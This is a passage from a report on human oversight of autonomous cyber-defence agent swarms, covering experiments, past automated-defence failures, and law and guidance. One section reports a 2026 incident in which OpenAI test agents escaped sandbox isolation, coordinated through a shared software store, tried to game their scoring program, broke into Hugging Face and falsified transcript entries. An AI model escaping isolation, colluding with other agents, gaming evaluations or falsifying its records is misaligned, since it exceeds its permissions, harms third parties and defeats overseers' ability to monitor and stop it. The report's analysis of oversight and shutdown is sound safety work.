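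*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* later formally defined the idea. Whether it applies to network defence depends on how the agents coordinate. Agents that repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their neighbours, as in the Smith Institute's simulations, resemble Walker's robots. Suppose an operator orders them to route mail away from a suspect server, sees after 20 seconds that only half have done so, and reverses the order. Some agents may still be carrying out the first order when the second arrives, and mail could end up split between two routes.

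An operator who wants to redirect a swarm should therefore check whether the last order has taken effect before giving another. However, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* describes both understanding a swarm's state and predicting a command's effect as very challenging. Waiting 20 seconds would matter little against the average breakout time of 29 minutes, but it would use up most of the fastest breakout time, 27 seconds.

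Unlike redirecting Walker's robots, stopping them required no agreement between neighbours, because each robot responded to a stop order by switching off its motors. An emergency stop for defensive agents should work the same way, so that people can use it while the agents are still responding to an earlier order.

### Experiments in cyber-defence

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) recruited 83 software and IT workers online to play a defence game, and analysed results from the 80 who finished. In each of 40 rounds, the participant chose one of six points in a simulated cloud network to protect, while a learning attacker chose one to target. Half of the 80 also saw forecasts based on the attacker's behaviour. Performance was the share of the network's data that stayed safe, weighted by value.

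The forecasts produced no statistically reliable improvement overall. In the last ten rounds, when the attacker had mostly stopped choosing at random, the group with forecasts protected 0.015 more on a scale from 0 to 1. This small difference (Hedges' g = 0.23, about a quarter of a standard deviation) could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The experiment had too few participants to detect a small benefit reliably. Participants also chose which version of the game to join, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

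People were more likely to protect the same point again after a success than after a failure, but the automated defenders were not. An attacker who noticed this habit could exploit it. Neither kind of defender was consistently better, since the automated ones led in rounds 11 to 20 and the people led in the last 20 rounds. The participants were defending the network themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would supervise a defender.

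Aref and colleagues also review research closer to supervision. On average, people working with AI fall short of whichever of the two is better alone, mainly in decision tasks. Showing the AI's confidence helped people when that confidence was accurate and hurt them when it wasn't. In another experiment, an AI teammate that lied lowered its team's score over successive rounds, as a compromised defensive agent might.

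In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*, Du, Prebot and Gonzalez (2024) of Carnegie Mellon University had people and a computer model of human learning defend the same simulated network. The model, which chooses actions based on remembered experience, made decisions similar to people's against two different attackers. Such a model could help designers predict how an analyst would respond to a new interface, but similar choices don't show that people would trust the model as a partner. The group has since run experiments on teams of people and defensive agents, according to its laboratory's newsletter (DDMLab, 2025).

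The British ARCD programme studied trust more directly. The company Tulpa interviewed more than ten military stakeholders about what they would need from defensive agents. The programme then built prototypes and had military users evaluate them, to explore whether different degrees of autonomy could help build trust. *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), by the consultancy Frazer-Nash, describes this work but does not give the number of users, the measure of trust or the results. It therefore does not show which degree of autonomy the users supervised best.

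*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of an AICA prototype with human teams at a 2022 NATO exercise in Estonia. Three of the six teams, chosen at random, received the agent. The teams attacked one another while defending networks and power supplies at an imaginary military base. Argonne National Laboratory, which developed the prototype, says that a power cut of more than ten minutes could take critical systems offline. The researchers measured how long systems stayed up and asked the teams for their assessments. They concluded that both the agent's automated responses and its interaction with operators needed more work.

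Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than most, but six teams are too few for firm conclusions. Even if all three teams with the agent had done better than all three without it, chance alone would produce that result about once in 20 such exercises.

### Too much trust and too many requests

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention that follows a long run of alerts, many of them false. *Approval fatigue* is a similar loss of attention in which people begin to approve requests without reading them.

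*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* describes an experiment in which participants used an AI tool to sort alerts in a simulated security operations centre, where analysts monitor an organisation's networks. The wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts affected whether participants relied on the tool too much or remained sceptical of it. An agent that reports high confidence in every decision may therefore lead some analysts to stop checking its decisions and others to distrust them.

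Albanese, Goldgof and colleagues (2026) consider the volume of alerts overwhelming and propose language-model agents that learn from analysts how to handle them. This could reduce alert fatigue, but the agents might learn an analyst's bad habits. If each agent needed permission to act, analysts would receive approval requests in place of some of the alerts.

An analyst who handled 42 requests an hour for eight hours would see 336 in a shift. If 1 percent of them were wrong, approving everything unread would be correct 99 percent of the time, and the three or so mistakes might not become visible until later. The analyst would have little reason, from experience, to think careful reading was worthwhile. None of the experiments above measured how soon people in this position stop reading, so their results can't be used to set a safe number of requests per shift.

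Reducing the number of requests almost to zero is also unsafe. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people lose track of a system when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded. An analyst who receives one request a month from the agents may take a long time to understand it.

### Four ways to supervise

The drone experiment's averages allow a rough comparison of supervisory roles in a five-minute attack if we treat them as times per problem. We must also assume that network decisions take about as long as drone decisions, which nobody has established.

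| Role | What is possible in five minutes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Three decisions if the analyst is already watching; none if the first request goes unnoticed for the average time | The agent waits while the intruder continues |
| Vetoing within 30 seconds | A few simple decisions, if they arrive separately | An unread warning counts as consent |
| Setting rules in advance | Any number of actions that the rules cover | The rules may not fit the attack |
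| Reviewing afterwards | Nothing during the attack itself | Review can't recover a wiped disk |

Approval is more realistic in the average criminal intrusion. In 29 minutes, an analyst could decide about 21 cases in a row, or 18 if the first case went unnoticed for the average time.

Under a veto, the agent proceeds unless someone objects within 30 seconds, which is much less than the 81.5 seconds an average drone problem took to solve. Rejecting a single action may be quicker than replanning a flight, so an attentive analyst could still catch an obvious mistake. But if eleven agents announce actions together, the analyst has less than three seconds for each, and most of the actions would go ahead without anyone having considered them.

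Rules set in advance are the only form of human direction that works at any speed. They require people to decide which systems matter most and what may be sacrificed to protect them. Military teams already make such choices. *Locked Shields*, NATO's large cyber-defence exercise, had 17 defending teams in 2025, and *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* treats setting priorities among systems and allocating resources as two of a defence leader's most critical decisions. However, a rule never to isolate the booking server might be wrong if an intruder starts copying its data.

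Review after an attack can correct the rules and remove false lessons before the next one, but it depends on people identifying which agent caused the damage. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studies how people assign responsibility when several agents contribute to an outcome that appears only later. Reviewers would face this problem if one agent shared a false report and another isolated a healthy server because of it. If they blamed the second agent, they would leave the cause uncorrected.

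### Which decisions to leave to people

Frazer-Nash argues that attacks will soon be too fast and too numerous for the limited number of human defenders. The drone experiment supports part of this argument, because people can't approve every action during an attack that takes minutes. But this doesn't mean they should approve none, since most of the delay came from people not noticing problems.

Others would reserve human judgement for consequential decisions. A commentary published by AFCEA, a military communications association, proposes that machines handle fast tactical responses while a commander judges whether the mission is still meeting its goals. *A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) matches the degree of autonomy to the complexity and risk of each task. For nuclear sites, Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues keep people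 involved whenever an action affects how a system behaves (*Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, 2026). These are proposals. None of the experiments above compared a group that approved every action with one that approved only serious actions.

The measured times still support reserving approval for serious actions, particularly if agents can first contain an attack in a way that can be undone. An agent could isolate the booking server at once and ask before wiping it. If the analyst took six minutes to notice the request and decide, the company would lose six minutes of bookings, but the intruder would be cut off and the disk would stay intact. The British National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC's) method for ranking actions by risk could help designers decide which ones need approval.

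This arrangement fails if too many serious decisions arrive together. At 81.5 seconds each, 40 requests to wipe isolated servers would take one analyst 54 minutes. Grouping requests with the same apparent cause could reduce the 40 decisions to one, but if all 40 agents shared the same mistake, the analyst could wipe 40 healthy servers with one approval.

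## What deployed automated defences and real agent groups have done

Mistakes shared by many machines have already done serious damage on real networks. Four cases are especially relevant to defence swarms: an experimental program at Xerox that replaced its lost parts, a worm that tried to repair the computers it infected, a security update that crashed millions of machines, and a group of AI agents that broke into another company's systems. None was a defence swarm, but each shared knowledge or spread copies of itself as a swarm might.

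Records like these can show that a failure is possible and what ended it, but not how often it happens, because operators rarely publish anything about uneventful days or mistakes small enough to fix quietly. The most detailed account often comes from the organisation responsible for the failure, which knows the most about it but also has the most to lose by disclosing it.

### The Xerox worm

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes an early program that regenerated itself. The worm was a tool for spreading work across the more than 100 networked computers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, many of which were idle at night. Each of its segments ran on a different computer.

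Each segment stored the number of machines the worm should have and regularly sent its status to the others. If one went silent for long enough, the rest treated it as dead and selected one segment to find a replacement. That segment queried machines one at a time. When it found an idle one, it sent a request to restart over the network and supplied a copy of its own program to load.

One night the researchers left a small worm running, and the next morning they found dozens of crashed machines. When they restarted one, it briefly ran its usual memory test before the worm took it over and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspect that a copy of the program was corrupted while moving between machines and could no longer start properly.

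Restarting didn't help because a machine running the memory test reported itself as idle, which made it available to the worm. Each new segment crashed immediately, so the worm was still short of segments and kept looking for more machines. The mechanism for replacing lost segments worked as its designers intended, but it spread the fault because it treated every crash as a loss and started another copy of the faulty program.

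The researchers couldn't tell which machines still held live segments, and some machines were in locked rooms. But they had prepared for something like this. From a separate control program, they sent a message that ordered every running worm to stop, and all worm activity ceased. About 100 crashed machines were left around the building. Nobody could restart them over the network, because they weren't running any program that could receive the command.

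The stop message worked, but the network was up, no adversary controlled a segment, and the segments still running could act on it. A compromised defensive agent might ignore such a message, and an agent in an isolated part of the network wouldn't receive it.

As another precaution, the worm programs contained no code for writing to a local disk. This limited the damage, because they couldn't destroy files on any disk left in an idle machine. A defensive agent can't be fully restricted in this way, because it needs to change files to remove malware or restore a server.

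Shoch and Hupp also found that a worm could grow too large even if no copy was corrupted. If a fault cut the network in two, each half of a two-segment worm would treat the other as lost and replace it. When the connection returned, there would be two worms with two segments each. By the same rule, if nine defensive agents were split into groups of five and four, each group would grow back to nine. Their owners would then have eighteen agents, with eighteen votes and eighteen irreversibility budgets, although they had approved only nine. An enemy could cause this by temporarily cutting a link.

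Waiting longer before declaring a segment lost reduces this risk but slows recovery. Some of the Xerox worms replaced segments after a single lost message, while others reacted so slowly that they died out. The worms worked better when the researchers had segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that repeatedly failed to hear from the others treated itself as faulty and shut down. This rule is sensible in an office building, but on a contested network an enemy could use jamming to make healthy defenders shut down.

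Shoch and Hupp also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network, logged changes in each segment, and could shrink or stop a worm that grew beyond set limits. They don't report how often it had to intervene. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble until people stopped them, in one case after more than a month. The watcher is an early example of the outside controller that later designs rely on.

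### A worm that tried to help

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. A week after Blaster appeared, a second worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster if it found it, then tried to install Microsoft's patch to close the flaw.

The US Navy's main network had little to gain from Welchia's removal of Blaster. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the Navy's antivirus software already recognised Blaster and had kept it out. The software didn't recognise Welchia, whose traffic brought web services on 50,000 computers almost to a standstill. According to IT World Canada, the trouble began on a Monday afternoon and affected only the unclassified part of the network. The Navy had contained the worm by Wednesday morning but still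 had machines to clean.

Accounts of the damage differ. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) calls the incident the network's first serious shutdown, while the Navy insisted that the network was never taken offline. Nicholas Weaver (2003), a security researcher at Berkeley, cited a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable, and argued in a message to a security mailing list that this should end the case for "defensive worms". The sources agree that the disruption was severe and that the volume of traffic caused it.

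The Department of Veterans Affairs had coped well with Blaster, but Welchia hit it hard because many of its machines were still unpatched. Patching didn't give complete protection either. In Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, a representative of the antivirus company Symantec explains that the worm could also get in by another route, and that its traffic could cripple a large network even after administrators had installed the patch. Welchia was supposed to clean up after Blaster, but he says it was preventing administrators from doing so. Symantec had a commercial interest in the threat, but its description of the traffic matches the Navy's.

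Although Welchia was apparently meant to do good, the owners of these computers had no control over it. It ran without their permission, didn't report to them where it was running, and had no command they could use to slow or stop it, so they had to treat it as malware. Symantec released a way to detect it on the Monday night, and the Navy's contractor began installing this within minutes, but by then the worm had reached thousands of machines. Welchia was programmed to expire by 1 January 2004, but that was more than four months after its release and too late to help.

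The worm also overrode the Navy's deliberate decision to test the patch before installing it everywhere, because earlier patches had caused problems. The delay proved damaging, and an officer responsible for the network later said he wished the patch had gone out two days sooner. The Internal Revenue Service used automated tools and still couldn't finish patching in time. These delays are a good argument for faster automated repair by a system that the owner can direct. Whether anyone may lawfully repair another person's computer is a separate question.

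Limits on individual agents wouldn't have prevented the overload, because one copy of Welchia generates little traffic when it looks for other machines. Thousands of copies searching at once can fill a network. The same could happen if every member of a defence swarm scanned its neighbours after an alarm. Its operators would need to limit the group's total traffic, as Sahoo's framework limits the group's total irreversible actions.

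### One update on 8.5 million computers

Unlike the owners of computers infected by Welchia, CrowdStrike's customers chose to install its sensor, a program that watches a Windows computer and can block attacks on it. CrowdStrike regularly sends its sensors files of new detection rules so that they can recognise new kinds of attack without a new version of the program. These rules are a simple form of shared knowledge, distributed from a central source.

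On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed the computers it was meant to protect. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule, introduced that February, that could examine 21 pieces of information about an event, although the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st item, so the sensor never had to look for it. One of two rules released in July required a particular value. Sensors then tried to read the missing item, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

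Several layers of testing missed the mismatch. The program that checked new rules compared them with the written definition, which specified 21 items, rather than with what the sensor supplied. The automated tests used rules that accepted anything in the 21st position. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type of rule with one example, but it didn't run every later rule on a real sensor. Several rules of this type had already worked in the field because none of them used the faulty part.

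CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that computers could receive it for 78 minutes, until 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of these devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

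Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes affected machines as stuck in a loop of restarts. The sensor loads while Windows is still starting, so that it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. This early start also made the failure hard to fix remotely, because a machine that crashes each time it starts may never stay up long enough to download a correction. People therefore had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft published instructions and scripts, and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers.

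According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97 percent of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, almost eleven days after the release. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery. The percentages include computers that never crashed, so they don't show how long a typical affected customer waited.

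The incident shows how common-mode failure can occur in a large, professionally run defence. It is not evidence that AI makes bad decisions, because CrowdStrike says the faulty file contained hand-built behavioural rules, separate from the AI models in the sensor. Voting would not have helped, because every sensor that evaluated the rule would have failed in the same way. Replacing failed sensors would have helped little, since a new sensor installed during those 78 minutes would probably have received the same file.

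The company made several changes:

- Its build tools now check that the number of items in the definition matches the number the code supplies.
- The sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it.
- Staff test every new rule, including rules that require a particular value in each position.
- New rules go to a small group of machines first, then to wider groups after a waiting period, and the company can withdraw them if problems appear.
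- Customers can choose when and where to install new rules.

The check inside the sensor is the most basic of these, because it prevents this kind of faulty rule from crashing the machine however the rule arrives. Staged release limits the damage from mistakes that nobody has thought to check for. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1 percent of the affected computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

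Staged release works well for crashes, which are obvious almost immediately. It works less well for a rule that mistakes the nightly backup for theft, because the rule does no visible harm until the backup runs. Each stage would have to last at least a day to catch it, and some errors would take until the end of the month to appear. Similarly, a company that uses customer controls to delay an update can learn from other customers' failures, but it goes without protection against new attacks while it waits, as the Navy did while it tested its patch.

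### Agents that were meant to be isolated

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI created a communication channel that nobody had planned, unlike the one CrowdStrike had built to distribute its rules. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. The agents weren't defenders, and they weren't supposed to work together. Each was confined to its own sandbox, cut off from the internet and from other agents. But they all got software from one shared store, and they found that they could leave messages for one another there.

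Some of them got past the controls on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the message board.

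Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat by deceiving the program that scored their work had been given tasks that an unintended flaw in the test had made impossible. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's account, describes the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. But Wijk and colleagues, who later read the agents' messages and reasoning, conclude that most were trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

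Some agents began to organise the others, although nobody had assigned them roles. One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it. The agents also adopted words for claiming a task and for holding or vetoing one another's actions, although these arrangements sometimes broke down into conflict. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest.

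Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined soon after it began, although some took part only briefly. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task. They joined because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. The laboratory experiments showed the same broad pattern, with healthy agents adopting whatever the rest of the group relied on, but this attack was on a larger scale and did real damage.

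Supervisors of a defence swarm can't assume they know every channel through which its members share knowledge. Any service that several agents can write to may become one, including a service meant only for storing software. An operator who removes a bad rule from the swarm's official memory might therefore leave a copy elsewhere.

### Warnings before and after the break-in

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier opportunities to intervene.

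| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a test whose agents are exchanging messages; the staff on call advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloads the store; staff find unauthorised administrator access and take the store offline |
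| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and stops the tests |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
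| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a further version from the same family of models |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. The June alert is the most instructive because the monitoring worked. The alert reached people with the authority to stop the test, who investigated and let it continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet realise that the messages between agents mattered. Having a person on the loop didn't help when that person saw one suspicious test rather than a group of agents learning to cooperate.

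Hugging Face detected and blocked the agents before OpenAI knew they had got out. A large share of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine, and activity fell. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI discovered its role a week later, after it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, singles out this discovery as the most striking detail of the story.

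On 20 July, OpenAI's staff stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. There was no single stop message like the one at Xerox, and it took until 29 July to find and shut down the last known version from the model's family. To stop every member of a group, an organisation first needs a complete list of the members and of the models they run on.

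What the agents had learned also remained after their runs were ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access without repeating their predecessors' work. A swarm that replaced compromised members without cleaning its shared memory could fail in the same way.

Lessons may also have survived through training. OpenAI reports that the agents that set up the new board in July ran on a model trained while the earlier board existed. This is consistent with the model having learned to look for such a channel, but the agents also had the same kind of shared store and could have discovered this use for it on their own.

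The incident also weakens confidence in agents' own records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7 percent) contained false entries, because agents had found a way to make it look as though they had run a different command. The examples investigators found were small tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the same transcripts. More extensive falsification might have been harder to spot. To meet CSET's auditability requirement, records would therefore need to come from equipment that the agents can't alter.

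Wijk and colleagues had unusual access to OpenAI's data and spent six days on its premises, but their independence was limited. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The transcripts were so long that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. They didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report or assess its safeguards, so their investigation doesn't confirm OpenAI's statement that the monitoring it uses in its public products would have flagged the attack.

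### How the failures ended

| Case | Cause | How it spread | What stopped it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox worm | Probably a corrupted copy | Automatic replacement of lost segments | A stop message prepared in advance | About 100 machines needed restarting on the spot; time not reported |
| Welchia, in the Navy's network | A design that generated too much traffic | Copying itself through a security flaw | An antivirus update and cleaning | Contained in under two days, with cleaning still to do |
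| CrowdStrike update | A rule that required information the sensor didn't supply | The company's own update service | Withdrawal of the file after 78 minutes | Almost eleven days until sensor numbers were back to normal |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Agents seeking ways to cheat, and a flaw in their isolation | Messages and files in a shared store | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI stopped the tests a week later | OpenAI was still finding related models to shut down nine days after that |

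The recovery times measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, but they do show that much work remained after the spread stopped. The Xerox message halted the worm but didn't get the machines running again. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in little more than an hour, but restoring its customers' machines took days. A shutdown order for a defence swarm wouldn't restore machines either. Operators would also need a way to start each machine without its defensive agent, preferably remotely. Starting this way would leave the machine unprotected for a time, and an intruder might try to trigger such a start, so the people in charge would have to decide beforehand which machines may run without the agent.

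In all four cases, the remedy came from outside the group that was failing. The researchers at Xerox used a separate control program, the Navy relied on an antivirus company, CrowdStrike acted through its central service, and Hugging Face closed off its own systems. This supports the case for an outside controller, but less strongly than it seems to, because a group of agents that corrected its own mistake would probably never have led to an incident report.

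The time people had to respond differed in each case. At Xerox, a problem that developed overnight could wait until people arrived in the morning. CrowdStrike's update affected millions of machines within 78 minutes, enough time for a person to stop a staged release but not to examine every machine. At OpenAI, people had weeks of warning about the agents. Faster automatic shutdown might have helped there, but so would a rule to stop the test after any unplanned communication between agents until someone had explained it.

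### AI defenders on live networks

None of the four cases involved an AI defender that chose the wrong action on a live network. CrowdStrike's failure came closest, though the company says its AI wasn't at fault. The British test network and the NATO exercise described earlier involved real equipment or real teams, but under controlled conditions. Evidence from ordinary use in 2025 and 2026 would be more valuable than any of these.

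Such cases may have happened even though this section reports none. If an agent isolates a healthy booking server for ten minutes, the company can reconnect the server and may record the event as a routine outage. Neither the company nor the agent's vendor has much reason to publish the mistake. Large failures are harder to hide, so the public record would contain more large failures than small ones even if small ones were far more common.

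Vendors' success figures alone can't replace an independent assessment. Suppose an agent isolates 1,000 machines in a year, of which 950 were infected and 50 were healthy. A vendor could truthfully advertise 950 intrusions contained without mentioning the 50 healthy machines. An independent assessor would need records of all 1,000 decisions and a way to establish which machines were infected without relying on the agent's judgement. The assessor would also need to look for infected machines that the agent did not isolate.

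The Decoder reports that METR has proposed questions for investigators to answer after an AI agent misbehaves. These include which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether different copies colluded. Investigators would then look for the cause in the model's training and check whether the developer's fix addresses it. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

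For a defence swarm, investigators would also need to know what each member had received from the others, which version of the rules each replacement loaded, and how many members were running at each moment. They should record both when a person first had enough information to stop the swarm and when someone stopped it. At OpenAI, 23 days passed between those two moments, if the alert of 27 June counts as the first.

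## Law, military doctrine and official guidance

Most government rules on human control of autonomous machines cover weapons or products that can injure people. A swarm that only defends computer networks falls outside many of these rules, and the documents that fit it best are voluntary guidance. The rules and guidance set out what authorities require, recommend or plan, but they don't show that the controls work.

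### A weapons directive that leaves out cyberspace

The best-known American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

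The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted this exclusion, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it in March. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so an agent that only protects its owner's machines would probably stay outside it even if a new version dropped the cyberspace exclusion.

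Defensive agents are exempt from some weapons rules that would suit them. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within its commander's limits must end it or get more input from an operator. If a commander had confined Blue-17 to its own device, a similar rule would have stopped it from overwriting Blue-23 without an answer. A modified weapon also needs fresh approval if its algorithms or missions have changed so much that the earlier review no longer covers it. This rule would be hard to apply to a swarm that learns, because many small lessons could together change its behaviour as much as a new program would, even if none was big enough to trigger a review.

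The directive is more lenient when time is short. It waives senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the targets are equipment. These weapons are the closest physical counterpart to a defence swarm. An operator must still be able to watch and halt them, which a swarm couldn't guarantee once an enemy had jammed its link.

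This text may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline.

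### Duties that still cover military agents

A separate 2020 memorandum sets out the department's ethical principles for AI, which are worded to cover its AI capabilities in general and so apply to military defensive agents. One principle, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. In a swarm, that ability would have to extend to replacement agents, but the principle doesn't specify how fast or complete a shutdown must be.

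The June memorandum covers AI throughout the national security agencies and makes no exception for cyberspace. It requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. Again there is no threshold, so it's unclear whether a swarm would qualify if operators could correct 90 of its 100 members. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so an order that AICA's command node generated by itself would have no obvious place in it.

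Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a supplier from quietly sending a bad rule to every member of a swarm, but it could also delay a correction. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, and a supplier that needed permission first might take longer. Agencies could avoid this delay by approving withdrawals in advance and keeping case-by-case approval for new rules.

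The memorandum also orders a joint strategy for managing AI risks and standard methods for testing national-security AI, both due within 120 days (by late October 2026). Either could define "controllable" in terms an inspector can measure, although some of the testing methods may be classified.

American targeting doctrine anticipates that people will approve fewer individual actions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them. The stated reason is the speed of future warfare, which is also the usual argument for autonomous cyber defence. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement could be consistent with the doctrine, because it described present practice rather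 than a possible future.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to bring it to a halt in a safe state.

Many defence swarms would fall outside these requirements. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A civilian swarm would most likely count as high-risk if it were a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a water or electricity supply. But recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from that class.

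A swarm guarding a water company's computers would therefore probably not need to meet Article 14. The exclusion makes sense for a tool that only raises alarms, because the water keeps flowing if the tool fails, but it makes less sense for an agent that can isolate the machine controlling the pumps. A swarm that also ran the pumps would be harder to exclude, because it would no longer serve only cybersecurity.

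European data-protection law still applies when agents read emails or logs about identifiable people. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on network security, requires operators of essential services to manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents, which could include an outage caused by the operator's own swarm. These laws hold an organisation responsible for what its agents do, but they don't require a way to stop every agent at once.

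### Acting on other people's computers

An agent may trace an attack to a computer that the agent's owner doesn't control. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access, and neither has a general exemption for helpful intentions. People who released a program like Welchia to repair strangers' machines could face prosecution. It is less clear whether an agent's accidental intrusion would be a crime, because these offences also depend on what the people responsible knew or intended. The agent's owner might still have to pay for the damage.

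The owner can authorise agents on its own machines and, by agreement, on those of partners. These permissions can lapse without any agent detecting it. Suppose the booking company lets its swarm protect a supplier's server during a contract. When the contract ends, nobody removes the server from the swarm's list or changes the password. An agent that wipes the server a month later has acted without authority, even if its diagnosis was right. The list of machines a swarm may touch therefore needs expiry dates, as dangerous permissions do.

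Government swarms can also make a state responsible under international law. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and other organs, even when they exceed their instructions, so it could hardly escape responsibility for damage abroad by arguing that a program chose the target. Lawyers writing for NATO's cyber-defence centre in Tallinn have examined how these rules apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. A state can be responsible for an action that is lawful, however, and states disagree about how much interference with a foreign computer breaks international law. A commander can't expect an agent to settle that question during an attack, so the simplest safeguard is to deny agents the means to act on foreign machines.

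### Joint guidance from six agencies

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), a joint document from six cyber-security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The American agency CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026. It mainly concerns agents built on language models, whatever their purpose. It advises organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems.

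Few published defence designs would meet the agencies' guidance. An AICA agent, for example, has administrator privileges, and isolating a booking server is not a low-risk task. But the agencies also set out controls for high-impact actions, which implies that they expect agents to take some. They recommend starting with limited access and autonomy, extending both as evaluation justifies it, and withdrawing them after failures. On this reading, a swarm could begin by sorting alerts and later be allowed to isolate a server if evaluation supported it.

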